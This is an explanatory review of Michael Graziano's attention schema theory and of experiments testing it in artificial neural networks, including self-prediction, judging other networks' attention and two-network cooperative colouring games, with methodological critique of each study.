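# Michael Graziano's lab on attention schemas and cooperation between artificial agents

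## What is an attention schema, and why might it help agents cooperate?

An attention schema is an agent's simplified, predictive model of its own attention. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, proposed in 2011 that the human brain builds one. According to his attention schema theory, the model helps the brain control its attention, helps people work out what others are attending to, and leads people to say that they are conscious. Since 2021 his lab has tested parts of the theory in small artificial neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units whose connection strengths (called weights) change during training. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) studied the social part of the theory by asking whether networks that learn to predict their own attention get better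 at judging other networks' attention, have attention that is easier for other networks to judge, and work together better.

### Attention in a brain and in a transformer

Attention here means selecting some information to have more influence than the rest on what a brain or network does next. Brains need to be selective because they use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy, as Graziano notes in *For both consciousness and AI, attention is all you need*, and it can process only a few things deeply at a time.

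Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, describe the selection as a competition between signals at every stage from the eye to the cortex. A signal that wins grows stronger and has more effect on memory, decisions and movement. A sudden flash can win through its intensity, which neuroscientists call bottom-up attention. Goals can also influence the competition (top-down attention), as when someone scans a crowd for a friend in a red hat. People can also attend to a thought or a memory, so the winning signal need not come from the senses.

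A transformer, the network design behind most current chatbots, does something that looks similar. It cuts its input into pieces, such as fragments of words or patches of an image. For each piece, it computes a score against every piece in the input, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and builds a new version of the piece by mixing all the pieces in those shares. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes this as a weighted sum in which the weights reflect relevance to the computation at hand. The network learns the scoring rule. In a network that has to recognise golf balls, patches that show the ball might get large shares and patches of lawn very small ones.

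Researchers disagree about how much attention in the brain and attention in neural networks have in common. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, says the relationship is not always clear. Primate attention has a limited capacity and depends on internal states that change over time, and *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025) points out that ordinary vision transformers may lack both features. A network that takes in a whole scene at once does not have to select which parts to process. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) describes how top-down attention in the brain involves signals from higher regions that modulate the sensory areas. A standard transformer has no such separate controller and computes and applies its attention scores in the same pass.

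Farrell and colleagues accept that attention works by different mechanisms in transformers and brains, but argue that the same principle applies because in both, some features gain more influence over later processing, and so over behaviour. That seems right for the social half of the theory, which requires only that attention shapes what an agent does, but less convincing for the half about control. A model of attention can help with control only if the system has a controller, so we will learn rather little from transformers about how brains steer their attention.

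### From the body schema to the attention schema

Graziano built the theory on an analogy with the body schema, the brain's constantly updated model of the body. A person with closed eyes still knows whether an arm is up or down, because the brain tracks the arm's shape and position and predicts its movements. The model leaves out muscles, tendons and most other anatomy. It can also be wrong, as when people still feel a limb that has been amputated.

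Graziano and Webb explain why a model is useful by comparing two ways of learning to reach for an object. A brain could try out muscle forces and repeat whatever worked, or it could learn how forces relate to movements, keep track of where the arm is, and work out the forces it needs. The second way is far more flexible, but the reach misses if the model is wrong about where the arm is. One of their everyday examples is women who wore feathered hats. Their body schema, the brain's model of the body, stretched to include the hat, so they could get through doorways and into cars without crushing the feathers. The general principle in engineering is that a good controller contains a model of the thing it controls.

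Graziano proposes that the brain controls attention using a model of it, as it does with the arm. According to *A conceptual framework for consciousness* (Graziano, 2022), the model would contain the present state of attention and predictions of how it is about to shift and how it will affect decisions, emotions and memory. The model would leave out neurons and synapses, because the brain doesn't need that information to control attention.

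The body schema also seems to help people understand other people's postures, and an attention schema might similarly help them understand other people's attention. Graziano (2019), in *Attributing Awareness to Others*, imagines a machine that must predict what a man will do when he walks into a room with a doughnut on a table and a puddle on the floor in front of it. Even with a list of everything the man could do and information about his beliefs, desires and goals, the machine would still need to estimate what he is attending to. If he is hungry and has noticed the puddle, he will walk around it to reach the doughnut; if he hasn't noticed it, he will step in it. People mostly act on what they attend to, so a model of attention helps predict behaviour, and a brain that already has one for its own use could apply it to others.

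Some evidence suggests that the brain uses the same machinery to model its own attention and other people's. Brain imaging studies that Graziano reviews found activity in the temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back and side of the brain, when people judge what someone else is attending to. Parts of the same area are active in connection with a person's own attention. Damage there, especially on the right, can leave people unaware of one side of space and unable to direct attention to it. But the area probably takes part in many complex functions, as Graziano grants, and two different computations can take place in the same patch of cortex. Artificial networks allow a cleaner test because researchers can compare a network that has been given an attention schema with one that hasn't.

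According to the theory, the schema describes attention without its mechanics, so people who draw on it report something non-physical inside them that takes hold of objects and thoughts, and they call this conscious experience. In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) offers this as an explanation of why people make that claim, and denies that there is any further essence to explain. A network could benefit from an attention schema even if he is wrong about that.

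### The first machine test

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested the claim about control. Their agent, a small neural network, learned from rewards to play catch on a 10-by-10-pixel grid. A ball fell from the top along a path with an unpredictable bend, and the agent had to move a paddle underneath it. Random noise filled the grid except for the paddle's row and the agent's spotlight of attention, a movable 3-by-3-pixel window. The attention schema was a second grid that showed where the spotlight was and nothing about the ball.

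With the schema, the agent scored about 3.5 out of 5 for keeping its spotlight on the ball. An agent trained without one from the start scored about 0.4. The gap is surprisingly large, given that the agent could in principle already locate the spotlight from the clean patch it left in the noisy grid. The schema put that information into a form the network could use. Wilterson and Graziano acknowledge that a bigger network, or one with much more practice, might have managed without it.

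Graziano's lab had given its agent a ready-made schema. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), working outside the lab, instead gave an agent a marker that it could move independently of its spotlight. The agent learned to use the marker to track the spotlight. The marker gave only a hint of the spotlight's position, but the agent did as well as one with the exact position built in. It relied on the marker most at moderate noise levels, when the picture alone was a poor guide to where the spotlight was.

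Both experiments tested an agent's control of its own attention and nothing social. There was no second agent in either.

### What self-prediction does to a network

The link to cooperation came from a study of self-models, which are models that a system learns of its own states. An attention schema is one kind of self-model. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify images or text while also predicting the activations in one or more of their own layers. Activations are the numbers that a layer's units output for a given input. The study was a joint project of Graziano's lab and AE Studio, the company in Venice, California, that funded it. None of the networks used transformer attention, so they did not learn an attention schema.

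Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a single number, the loss. In this study the loss was:

L = w_c·L_c + (w_s/n)(â − a)²

L_c measures classification error. The vector a lists the network's n true activations, and â is the network's prediction of them, so the last term is the average squared error of the self-prediction. The researchers choose w_c and w_s, which set how much each kind of error counts.

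Unlike in most prediction problems, training here can change the target a as well as the prediction â, because the network's weights produce both. Suppose that one unit outputs 0, 4 and 8 for three different images, and the network predicts 4 every time. The average squared error is about 10.7. The network could lower it by learning which value goes with which image. It could also change the unit's outputs to 3, 4 and 5, which would cut the error to about 0.7 even if the network still predicted 4 every time. The classification term limits this simplification, because a unit that always outputs the same number doesn't help distinguish a handwritten 3 from an 8. Premakumar and colleagues therefore expected the networks to settle on simpler internal states that still let them do their main task.

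They measured simplicity in two ways, after removing the self-prediction outputs so that all the networks had the same structure. The first measure was the spread of the weights in the final layer. A narrow spread means that many weights are near zero, so the network makes little use of those connections. The second, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), estimates how many parameters a trained network effectively uses. It roughly measures how much freedom there is to shift the weights around the trained solution before the loss gets worse. More freedom means a lower score and a simpler network.

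| Task | Network | Values of w_s | Spread of weights | RLCT | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | One hidden layer of 64 to 512 units | 1 to 50 | Narrower, usually more so at higher w_s | Lower, more so at higher w_s | Close to 100%, little changed in most networks |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) | ResNet18, a standard image network, with an added layer | 0.5 to 2 | Narrower, with no steady trend | Lower, more so at higher w_s | No improvement |
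| IMDB (film reviews, by sentiment) | Word embeddings and one hidden layer | 100 and 500 | Narrower, more so at higher w_s | Lower, more so at higher w_s | Slightly better |

The exceptions were the smallest MNIST networks, those with 64 or 128 hidden units, when w_s was 20 or 50. Self-prediction dominated their training, so they failed to learn the digits properly. Their RLCT values were anomalous because training had not reached a stable solution to measure around.

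Complexity fell in three quite different networks, over ten training runs of each version, and the RLCT fell further as w_s rose, so the effect looks real. It is harder to say whether self-modelling causes it. The best discussion of this question is in the comments on AE Studio's own account of the work, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*. One reader described a network that shrinks its activations towards zero and always predicts zero. It would have a very low self-prediction loss without having a meaningful self-model. A penalty on large activations, which is an old and simple technique, might therefore produce the same fall in complexity.

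AE Studio replied that if the prediction is a linear function of the layer it predicts, Wa + b, then the error is the squared length of (W − I)a + b, where I is the matrix that leaves its input unchanged. A network could reach zero error by copying the layer, with W equal to I and b equal to zero. AE Studio reported that W moved towards I in training but stopped short of it. While that gap remains, smaller activations do generally mean a smaller error, much as the reader suspected. AE Studio added that the training signal also depends on how the activations vary together, so the network has to do more than shrink them. That may be so, but AE Studio had not yet run its planned direct comparison with an activation penalty.

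A later commenter on *Self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* suggested a more mundane explanation, that the extra task simply used up the networks' spare capacity. The breakdown of the smallest networks is consistent with this. The study had no control in which the networks learned an equally demanding second task about something other than themselves, which would have helped settle the question. The commenter also noted that the paper gives no figures for how well the networks predicted themselves, so it is hard to tell how much they got better at predicting and how much they merely became easier to predict.

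Premakumar and colleagues propose that networks which have made themselves easier to model should also be easier for other agents to model, and they compare them to dancers who can sense each other's next move and to lions that hunt in a pack. The more important gap for cooperation is that they never tested whether any other network could predict these ones. Their two measures do not settle the question, because both describe a network's weights, while another agent would have to work from its activations or its behaviour. If a network halves all its activations, its squared prediction error falls to a quarter, but the activations are no easier to predict for an observer who rescales them.

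### Two hypotheses

Farrell and colleagues drew two hypotheses from this work and from an earlier finding by Liu and colleagues (2023) that groups of networks coordinated better when the networks had attention schemas. The first is that an agent that learns to model itself becomes better at modelling others, because some of what it learns transfers. The second is that such an agent becomes easier for others to model, because self-modelling makes its internal states more regular.

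If a schema only helps an agent read others' attention, the agent should read every partner better, including partners without a schema, but be no easier to read itself. If a schema only makes the agent's own attention easier to read, its partners should read it better, but it should not read them any better. Either effect would help a group that has to coordinate, so improved teamwork alone cannot distinguish them. Farrell and colleagues therefore began with a task in which one network judges recordings of another's attention. They gave the schema to either network, to both or to neither.

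## Do networks with an attention schema read others better, or become easier to read?

In Farrell and colleagues' judging task, an attention schema made networks better at reading others, but it did far more to make them easier to read. A schema in the sender, the network whose attention the researchers record, raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average. A schema in the receiver, the network that judges the recording, raised it by about 6. These gains may not have come from self-prediction, because the schema networks could also switch off parts of their attention, an ability the control networks lacked.

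### A task borrowed from people

The task is adapted from one that Ziman, Kimmel, Farrell and Graziano gave to people in 2023. *Predicting other people's attention to understand their mind* (Gueguen and Lockwood, 2023) describes the original study, in which 118 people in eight experiments watched a bright spot move around a scene. Sometimes the spot followed the gaze of an earlier viewer. At other times the researchers had scrambled the path, reversed it, mirrored it or laid it over the wrong picture. People could tell the real paths from the altered ones in nearly every version, and could even tell two viewers' gaze patterns apart.

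People might notice a scrambled path just because it jumps about. A reversed path is a harder test because it visits the same places in moves of the same length, so spotting it takes some sense of how gaze moves over time. Ziman (2025), in *Modeling the Attention of Others*, reports that people relied on a combination of visual cues, and takes their success as support for the idea that people innately model others' attention.

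In the network version, a sender processes an image and the researchers record its attention. A receiver then gets either that recording or a scrambled one and has to tell which it is. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The people got no feedback, whereas the receivers trained on labelled examples. Someone who succeeds without feedback must already have some expectation of what attention looks like. A network trained on labels can use any regularity that separates the real recordings from the scrambled ones, even one that has little to do with attention. The receivers' accuracy therefore measures readability, or how well another network can learn to classify a sender's attention. It doesn't show that the receivers started with anything like a person's intuition.

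Each receiver first learned to classify images. Farrell and colleagues then froze all its weights except those in the final block of layers, and trained that block on the judging task. A receiver with a schema had therefore finished learning it before it was given any other network's attention to judge. This is a sensible way to test whether self-modelling transfers to modelling others, because the schema's contribution had to come from what the network had learned about images and about itself.

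### Inside the schema network

The schema's design comes from *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023). Schema networks and control networks both cut an image into patches and apply transformer attention with six heads. The heads work in parallel, and each produces a complete set of attention scores, so each can learn to pick out different relationships between patches. A control network uses these scores unchanged.

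In a schema network the scores are provisional. The first pass of attention feeds a recurrent module, which is a network that keeps a running internal state and updates it at each step. Two branches read from that state. One predicts what the network's final attention will be. The other produces a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that decides which attention scores survive:

A′ = A ∘ M

A holds the original scores, M is the mask, and the circle means multiplying each score by the matching entry of the mask. If a head gives four patches scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the mask is 1, 1, 0, 0, the scores become 0.4, 0.3, 0 and 0, so the last two patches contribute nothing through that head.

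All-or-nothing switches are awkward to train because a small change in the weights usually doesn't flip them. Liu and colleagues used two small networks, one whose output counts towards keeping each score and one whose output counts towards suppressing it. A technique called Gumbel-softmax turns these outputs into a binary choice. During training, it uses a smooth approximation of that choice, so the error can still be used to adjust the weights.

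The loss for a schema network combines its errors on the task and on self-prediction:

L = 0.95·L_task + 0.05·L_self

Self-prediction could have had more than a twentieth of the influence on training despite its small weight, because its influence also depends on how large the two errors are and how they respond to changes in the network's weights. As in the self-modelling networks of Premakumar and colleagues, training can lower the self-prediction error by simplifying what the network has to predict, and here the mask is easy to simplify. A mask that always switched off the same patches would be easier to predict than one that changed with every image, and the task error would limit this simplification only where the task needed the missing patches.

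Farrell and colleagues describe the network as using its predictions to modify its attention. The connection is looser in Liu and colleagues' design, where the same recurrent state produces both the mask and the prediction, but the prediction is not an input to the mask. In principle, a network could learn a useful mask and a poor prediction. So whether the schema networks controlled their attention using a model of it depends partly on what the recurrent state contained, which we can't determine from accuracy on the judging task.

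### The four accuracies

Farrell and colleagues tested every combination of sender and receiver, with 27 accuracy scores for each.

| | Sender has a schema | Sender has no schema | Gain from the sender's schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver has a schema | 80.87% | 54.58% | 26.29 points |
| Receiver has no schema | 70.61% | 52.78% | 17.83 points |
| Gain from the receiver's schema | 10.26 points | 1.80 points | |

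The average gain was about 22 points from a schema in the sender (last column) and about 6 from one in the receiver (bottom row). Farrell and colleagues tested the scores with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which estimates each factor's average effect and checks whether that effect depends on the other factor. They concluded that a schema in either position improved performance, with a larger effect in the sender.

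However, the averages combine two very different results. With schema senders, a schema in the receiver cut the error rate by roughly a third, from about 29% to 19%. With control senders, it added less than two points to a score that was barely above chance. If a schema gave a network a general ability to read attention, it should have helped with both kinds of sender, but almost all the evidence for that hypothesis comes from schema senders.

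One possible reason is that the control senders' attention had very little pattern to detect. If a network spreads its attention almost evenly over an image, shuffling the scores barely changes the recording, and even an excellent judge will do little better than guess. If so, the receivers' schemas did help, but only with senders whose attention had a detectable pattern.

The schema receivers may instead have been good at reading networks built like themselves. They shared the senders' recurrent module and mask, so features learned from their own attention may have suited attention of the same type. That would still be transfer from self to other, but a narrower transfer than the theory needs, since people have to read partners who differ from them in many ways. The results for control senders can't separate the two accounts, because those senders were so hard to read that both receivers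 scored close to 50%.

The effect on the sender doesn't have this problem, because schema senders were much easier to judge for both kinds of receiver, including those that had no schema and so shared none of the sender's extra parts. Something about the schema networks' attention made it easier to tell from a scrambled version of itself.

### Were the schema networks just better learners?

A schema network has more parts than a control network, and extra parts can help with many tasks. To test for a general advantage, Farrell and colleagues first compared the networks on the image classification they had learned before the judging task, and found no significant difference.

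The second, a separate experiment, tested whether the schema helped networks learn any second task, since the judging task had involved retraining. Farrell and colleagues trained networks on one of three image classification tasks and then retrained them on another. Schema and control networks again performed about the same (t = −0.74, p = 0.46). Farrell and colleagues conclude that the schema's benefit was specific to tasks about attention.

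These comparisons are too weak to support that conclusion. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers commonly aim for at least 0.8. The reported power for the two comparisons was 0.11 and 0.06. A test with the usual 5% threshold would give a significant result 5% of the time even if the networks were identical, so with a power of 0.06, a real effect would produce a significant result only slightly more often than no effect would.

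Power depends on the effect size one assumes. A power of 0.11 is about what a t of −0.74 gives if the true difference equals the small one observed. Power calculated that way mostly repeats the information in the p-value. The chance of detecting a larger effect would be higher, but might still not be high. With 27 scores for each type of network, a standard test would detect a difference of half a standard deviation a little less than half the time, so failing to find a difference is quite compatible with a moderate one. It would be more convincing to test directly whether the schema helped more with judging attention than with classifying images, and to report the range of general advantages that the data could exclude.

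There is also some evidence that attention schemas can help a network that works alone. In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) put a different sort of schema into transformers. (Dianbo Liu, who led the work that Farrell and colleagues built on, is a co-author.) Their module compresses the raw attention scores into codes drawn from a limited, learned list, reconstructs the scores from those codes, and adds the reconstruction to the originals. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction as well as on the task. The list of codes is meant to become a simplified catalogue of the ways the network attends.

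Vision transformers with this module generally learned faster and classified images more accurately than plain ones. The largest gain, from 78.66% to 96.71% accuracy, came when one network had to answer two different questions about pictures of dot clusters. Saxena and colleagues also added the module to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small language model. Accuracy rose from 58.70% to 62.38% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but the score on a test of how similar two sentences are barely changed. But networks with some versions of the module did worse than the plain network when a single network had to answer eight yes-or-no questions about images of eyes, one for each diagnostic label. The module also made networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs more vulnerable to one type of deliberately misleading image.

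This doesn't contradict the results of Farrell and colleagues outright, because the two schemas work differently and some of Saxena and colleagues' tasks were much larger. The dot-cluster networks, for example, trained on five million pictures. A general benefit might appear only when a task is hard enough for the control of attention to matter. Still, Saxena and colleagues' findings make it risky to treat the null results as evidence that schemas help only with judging attention. Some of the receiver's 6 points could reflect a general advantage that the weak tests missed.

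The study by Saxena and colleagues also has a weakness. They compared their networks with plain transformers that lacked the module, so the gains could come from the extra parameters, or from squeezing the scores through a short list of codes, even if the network has no useful model of its attention. This makes it hard to tell how much the schema itself helps a network on its own.

A general learning advantage could explain only the receiver's part of the result, because the sender does not learn the judging task. The sender processes an image while the researchers record its attention, so the explanation for the 22 points has to be in those recordings.

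### What the mask does to the recordings

The mask had set some of the attention scores in schema senders' recordings to zero, while control senders' recordings contained unmasked scores. That difference alone might make a scrambled recording from a schema sender easier to spot.

For example, a sender's mask might always switch off the four corners of a three-by-three grid of patches, giving them scores of zero. Shuffling the nine scores would put all four zeros back in the corners only once in 126 times. A receiver could then get almost every answer right with the rule "zeros in the corners means real", and could find that rule without understanding attention. A control sender's nine scores might instead all be close to one ninth. Shuffling them would change very little, so the receiver would have to learn from small differences that vary between images.

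Zeros alone don't support the objection, because if they fell in unpredictable places, moving them around would reveal nothing. The mask must also follow a regular pattern, which training on images could easily produce. Photographs often have their subject near the middle, for instance, so a network might benefit from switching off the edges, and it could learn this from the classification error without any self-prediction. Regular masks could also come from the self-prediction loss, as Farrell and colleagues would expect, since a regular mask is easier to predict. Both accounts lead to more readable senders and fit the near-chance scores for control senders.

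Training a network with the recurrent module and the mask but no self-prediction loss (a weight of zero instead of 0.05) would separate the effect of the mask from that of self-prediction. If receivers could still judge the network's attention with 70% or 80% accuracy, the mask would be the main reason it is easier to read. If accuracy fell to the low fifties, self-prediction would be a much more likely explanation. None of the three experiments that Farrell and colleagues report includes such a network. A reader of *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* found a similar gap in the earlier self-modelling study, where a simple penalty on large activations might have had the same effect as self-prediction.

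In the original work on the design, Liu and colleagues also did not describe a version that kept the mask and dropped the prediction. They tried removing the mask, applying it to the agent's actions, and applying it to the output of attention instead of the scores. The version with no mask was not among their two best, which hints that the mask matters, but they measured teams' rewards in games, not how readable the agents' attention was. They called their results preliminary and the advantage of the full schema marginal.

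A defender of the experiment could say that the mask is part of the schema. According to the theory, the brain models its attention in order to control it, so a network that could predict its attention but not change it would be a poor test. I think this reply is fair for the recurrent module, self-prediction loss and mask taken together, because adding all three did make these networks' attention easier for other networks to read.

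It does not support the more specific explanation Farrell and colleagues favour, which is that a network becomes easier to read because it has learned to predict itself.

The distinction matters to anyone who wants to use the finding, because a mask and a self-prediction loss are different things to build into a system. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, already treat the explanation as established. They cite the study by Premakumar and colleagues as showing that networks with an attention schema predict others better and adapt to become more predictable themselves. But the networks in that study had no attention schema, and no other network predicted them. The experiment by Farrell and colleagues is better evidence for the claim, but it doesn't separate the effect of self-prediction from the effect of the mask.

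## Do networks with an attention schema work together better?

In two studies, teams of networks with attention schemas earned slightly more reward than teams without them, but neither study established that the networks were predicting each other. In the more recent study, from Graziano's lab, pairs in which only one network had a schema behaved oddly. The network with the schema did little of the work, while its partner did more and more.

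### Ghosts and mazes

Graziano's lab took its network design from the first study. In that study, Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Mila institute in Montreal, compared five designs for agents that have to work in a team. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. One design had attention alone. Three added a recurrent module, which acts as a running memory, before, after or alongside the attention. The fifth had the full attention schema, with its mask.

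The agents played two games. In GhostRun, several agents move around a map where ghosts wander at random, and each agent can see only its own surroundings. At every step, each agent loses one point, plus another for every ghost that any agent can see. In MazeCleaners, two agents clean a 13-by-13 maze and share a reward for each part they clean.

Over ten training runs, the agents with a schema did best in GhostRun, both in the environment they had trained in and in an altered one. The full schema also came first in MazeCleaners. But the advantage was marginal, and its size is hard to judge because the researchers report the rewards only in plots. The most useful comparison is with the agents whose recurrent module came after their attention, because they had a memory too. Any advantage the schema gave over them can't have come from memory alone.

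One variant that chose its actions using the predicted output of attention instead of the real output did about as well as the full schema. This hints that the prediction contained much of what the agent needed, although training for reward could also have shaped the prediction.

GhostRun is a weak test of teamwork because an agent can do its share by keeping ghosts out of its own view, regardless of what its teammates attend to. MazeCleaners is a better test because two agents waste time if they head for the same dirty corner. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the schema could represent a teammate's attention in either game, and left that to future work. Normandale and colleagues nevertheless cite this study as one of four in which attention schemas consistently improved performance on cooperative tasks. Two of the four, the catch game study and the one by Piefke and colleagues, had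 only one agent.

### Colouring a picture together

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Improving How Agents Cooperate*, the first version of their paper, describe a game that depends more directly on prediction. Two networks see the same photograph and colour it in over many turns. On each turn, both choose which pixels to paint, and they can choose as many or as few as they like. Each network can see the paint from earlier turns and which of the two put it there, but not what its partner is choosing now. Both get the same reward, so the game can't show whether a network would help its partner at its own expense:

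R = 0.5·n_new / (1 + 1.7·n_overlap)

Here n_new is the number of new pixels the team paints on that turn, and n_overlap is the number that both networks chose.

A team that paints 100 new pixels earns a reward of 50 if no pixels overlap, 18.5 if one does and 2.8 if ten do. The first overlapping pixel reduces the reward by almost two-thirds, and each further one reduces it by less.

These figures are only an illustration. Putting the published average overlaps into the formula would not give the published rewards, because the average reward also depends on how the overlap is spread over the turns. Suppose a team paints 100 new pixels on every turn. If ten pixels overlap each time, the average reward is 2.8. If none overlap on one turn and 20 on the next, the average overlap is still ten, but the average reward is 25.7.

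The game tests the theory because what a network paints depends partly on what it attends to in the photograph, so a network that could predict its partner's attention could paint somewhere else. Unlike the receivers in the judging task, these networks never get a recording of each other's attention and would have to infer it from where their partner has painted.

Farrell and colleagues trained three kinds of team for 50 epochs of 6,000 turns each, and repeated the training 15 times.

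| Team | Mean reward | Compared with no schemas | Mean overlapping pixels | Compared with no schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks have a schema | 2.04 | 16% higher | 54.51 | 5.7% lower |
| One network has a schema | 1.91 | 9% higher | 54.89 | 5.0% lower |
| Neither network has a schema | 1.76 | | 57.79 | |

The rewards followed the order Farrell and colleagues had predicted. They plot 95% confidence bands around the training curves but report no significance test for the differences in reward. The mean rewards also cover all 50 epochs, including the early ones when the networks had learned little. A team that learned faster would therefore have a higher mean even if every team ended at the same level.

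The overlap results are harder to reconcile with those from the judging task. Adding a schema to one network reduced the overlap by 2.9 pixels, but adding one to the other network reduced it by only another 0.4. In the judging task, accuracy was clearly highest when both networks had a schema, so one might have expected the second schema to matter more here. The tasks differ enough that these results don't contradict each other. The second schema still raised the reward by 7%. Since the average overlap barely changed, most of that gain probably came from painting more new pixels or from having more turns with very little overlap.

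It would also help to know how well each type of network colours a picture alone, or beside a partner that paints at random. Farrell and colleagues report no such comparison, and their earlier checks for a general advantage covered only image classification. In a game of many turns, the schema networks' recurrent module might help them keep track of events, if it keeps its state from one turn to the next. (The paper leaves details of this kind to the published code.)

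Memory matters a great deal in some cooperative games. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues trained agents to make soup with partners of varying ability in a simulated kitchen. When the agents couldn't see their partners, those with a recurrent memory averaged 9.43 soups per episode and those without one averaged 1.08. Memory should make less difference in the colouring game, because the picture shows who has painted what. The kitchen agents also learned to represent their partners' abilities from reward alone, without an attention schema, so a schema isn't necessary for modelling a partner.

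### The lopsided team

When both networks had a schema, they painted similar amounts on average. The amount fell at first, then rose after about epoch 15, while the overlap went down. Two control networks also painted similar amounts, which levelled off around the same point.

The mixed teams behaved very differently. The schema network soon painted fewer pixels and never increased the number again. Its control partner painted more and more from about epoch 10 until the end of training.

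To explain this, Farrell and colleagues suggest that the schema network couldn't predict where its control partner would paint, so its best strategy was to paint little and avoid overlaps. In their account, the control network could predict the schema network, so it could safely paint a lot. This fits the results of the judging task, in which control networks' attention was much harder to judge. It would also explain why any skill the schema network had at judging others' attention helped it so little.

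A simpler explanation is that having one passive partner reduces the overlap, even if neither network predicts anything. Suppose two networks paint at random on an image of 10,000 pixels. If each chooses 500, they overlap on an average of 25 pixels (500 × 500 / 10,000). If one chooses 100 and the other 900, the total is the same, but the average overlap falls to 9. A turn with that overlap would earn about 30, compared with about 11 for a turn with an overlap of 25.

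This could also explain why the control network kept painting more. In the example, each extra pixel has a 5% chance of overlapping when the partner paints 500 pixels and a 1% chance when it paints 100. Training would therefore push the busier network to paint more, even if it learned nothing about where its partner paints.

Teams that learn from a shared reward often divide the work this unevenly. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the "lazy agent" problem and attribute it to agents seeing only part of the situation. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it can start when one agent learns something useful before the other. If the second agent then tries new actions, it may disrupt the first and lower the reward for both, so training discourages it from trying anything. *Unlocking the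 Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as a persistent problem that also affects teams of language models. The colouring game has a shared reward and hides each network's current choice from its partner, so a lazy agent would not be surprising.

This explanation doesn't account for why the schema network became the passive one. Perhaps the control network, which has fewer parts to train, learned something useful first. The mask alone probably didn't hold the schema network back, because pairs of schema networks learned to paint more as training went on.

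The other teams may have been lopsided too. If one of two identical networks became passive in each run, but which one varied at random, the two would still look balanced when averaged over 15 runs. Plotting the runs separately would show whether this happened.

The two explanations are closer than they seem. In a later version of the paper, Farrell and colleagues note that a network could become more predictable by making simpler moves. A network that hardly paints has very simple moves. The explanations differ on whether the control network had learned where its partner would paint, or only that its partner wouldn't paint much.

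### Separating prediction from passivity

The most direct measurement would compare the real overlap with the overlap expected by chance, given how many pixels each network painted. For each turn, one would scatter the same numbers of pixels at random over the unpainted parts of the image and count the overlaps. If the real overlap in the mixed teams was about the same, the passive partner would be enough to explain it. If the real overlap was much lower, the networks must have been avoiding each other.

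Even then, the networks might not have been predicting each other's attention. Two networks that train together could settle into a fixed habit, such as one painting the left half of every picture and the other the right. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) points out that agents trained together often end up with arbitrary conventions that work only among themselves. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes policies for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, that score well together but fail with partners that trained separately. A schema that helped networks settle on a convention would still be useful, but that wouldn't support the claim that they understand each other's attention.

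One could test for a fixed habit, such as a left-right split, by comparing a network's choices with those its partner made at the same stage of a different game. A left-right split would keep the overlap low even in these mismatched pairs. If the networks were responding to each other and to the particular picture, the overlap should be lower in the real games than in the mismatched ones.

In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used controls of this kind with mice and artificial agents. The artificial agents earned a reward when both reached a target within two time steps of each other, and they succeeded more often than a shuffled baseline. When the researchers hid the partner's position, successes fell sharply, but hiding it made no difference to agents that had learned to earn rewards separately. The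 researchers also removed the network units that were most active when an agent should wait for its partner or go ahead. This did far more damage than removing the same number of random units.

Farrell and colleagues could similarly hide which pixels the partner had painted. If the control network did just as well without that information, it could hardly have been using its partner's past moves to predict the next one.

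Researchers can also look for a model of the partner inside a network. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a fact from a network's internal state, to recover how fast a partner was at each of two kitchen tasks. The probes were no better than chance at the start of an episode and improved as the agent spent time with its partner. They did much worse on agents that could not influence which task the partner worked on, so networks may learn little about their partners when they have little use for the information. A probe in the colouring game could try to recover where the partner was about to paint. It would have to do better than a guess based only on the photograph and the existing paint, because both networks can see those. Normandale and colleagues also call for looking inside these small networks to test whether they use a model of their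 own attention to understand others.

An especially informative test for the mixed teams would be to replace the trained schema network with a dummy that painted the same number of pixels in random places. If the team's reward hardly changed, the control network had not been relying on where its partner painted. If the reward dropped, the dummy could be replaced with a schema network from a different training run. A control network that had learned how schema networks generally behave should soon do well with the new partner, whereas one that had learned only how its old partner behaved would do poorly.

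## Is this evidence that AI can be made prosocial?

The experiments are only weak evidence that AI can be made prosocial. They suggest that an attention schema can make small networks easier to interpret and slightly better at coordinating, but a network with no concern for its partner would have had the same incentive to coordinate. Graziano's public case is about machines that treat people well, which his lab's experiments did not test.

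### Graziano's case for conscious machines

Graziano was making this case well before his lab had any results on how networks interact. In a 2017 paper for engineers, he wrote that it may be impossible to build AI that is socially competent with people without understanding subjective awareness. In January 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, he made a stronger version of the argument in a *Wall Street Journal* essay titled "Without Consciousness, AIs Will Be Sociopaths".

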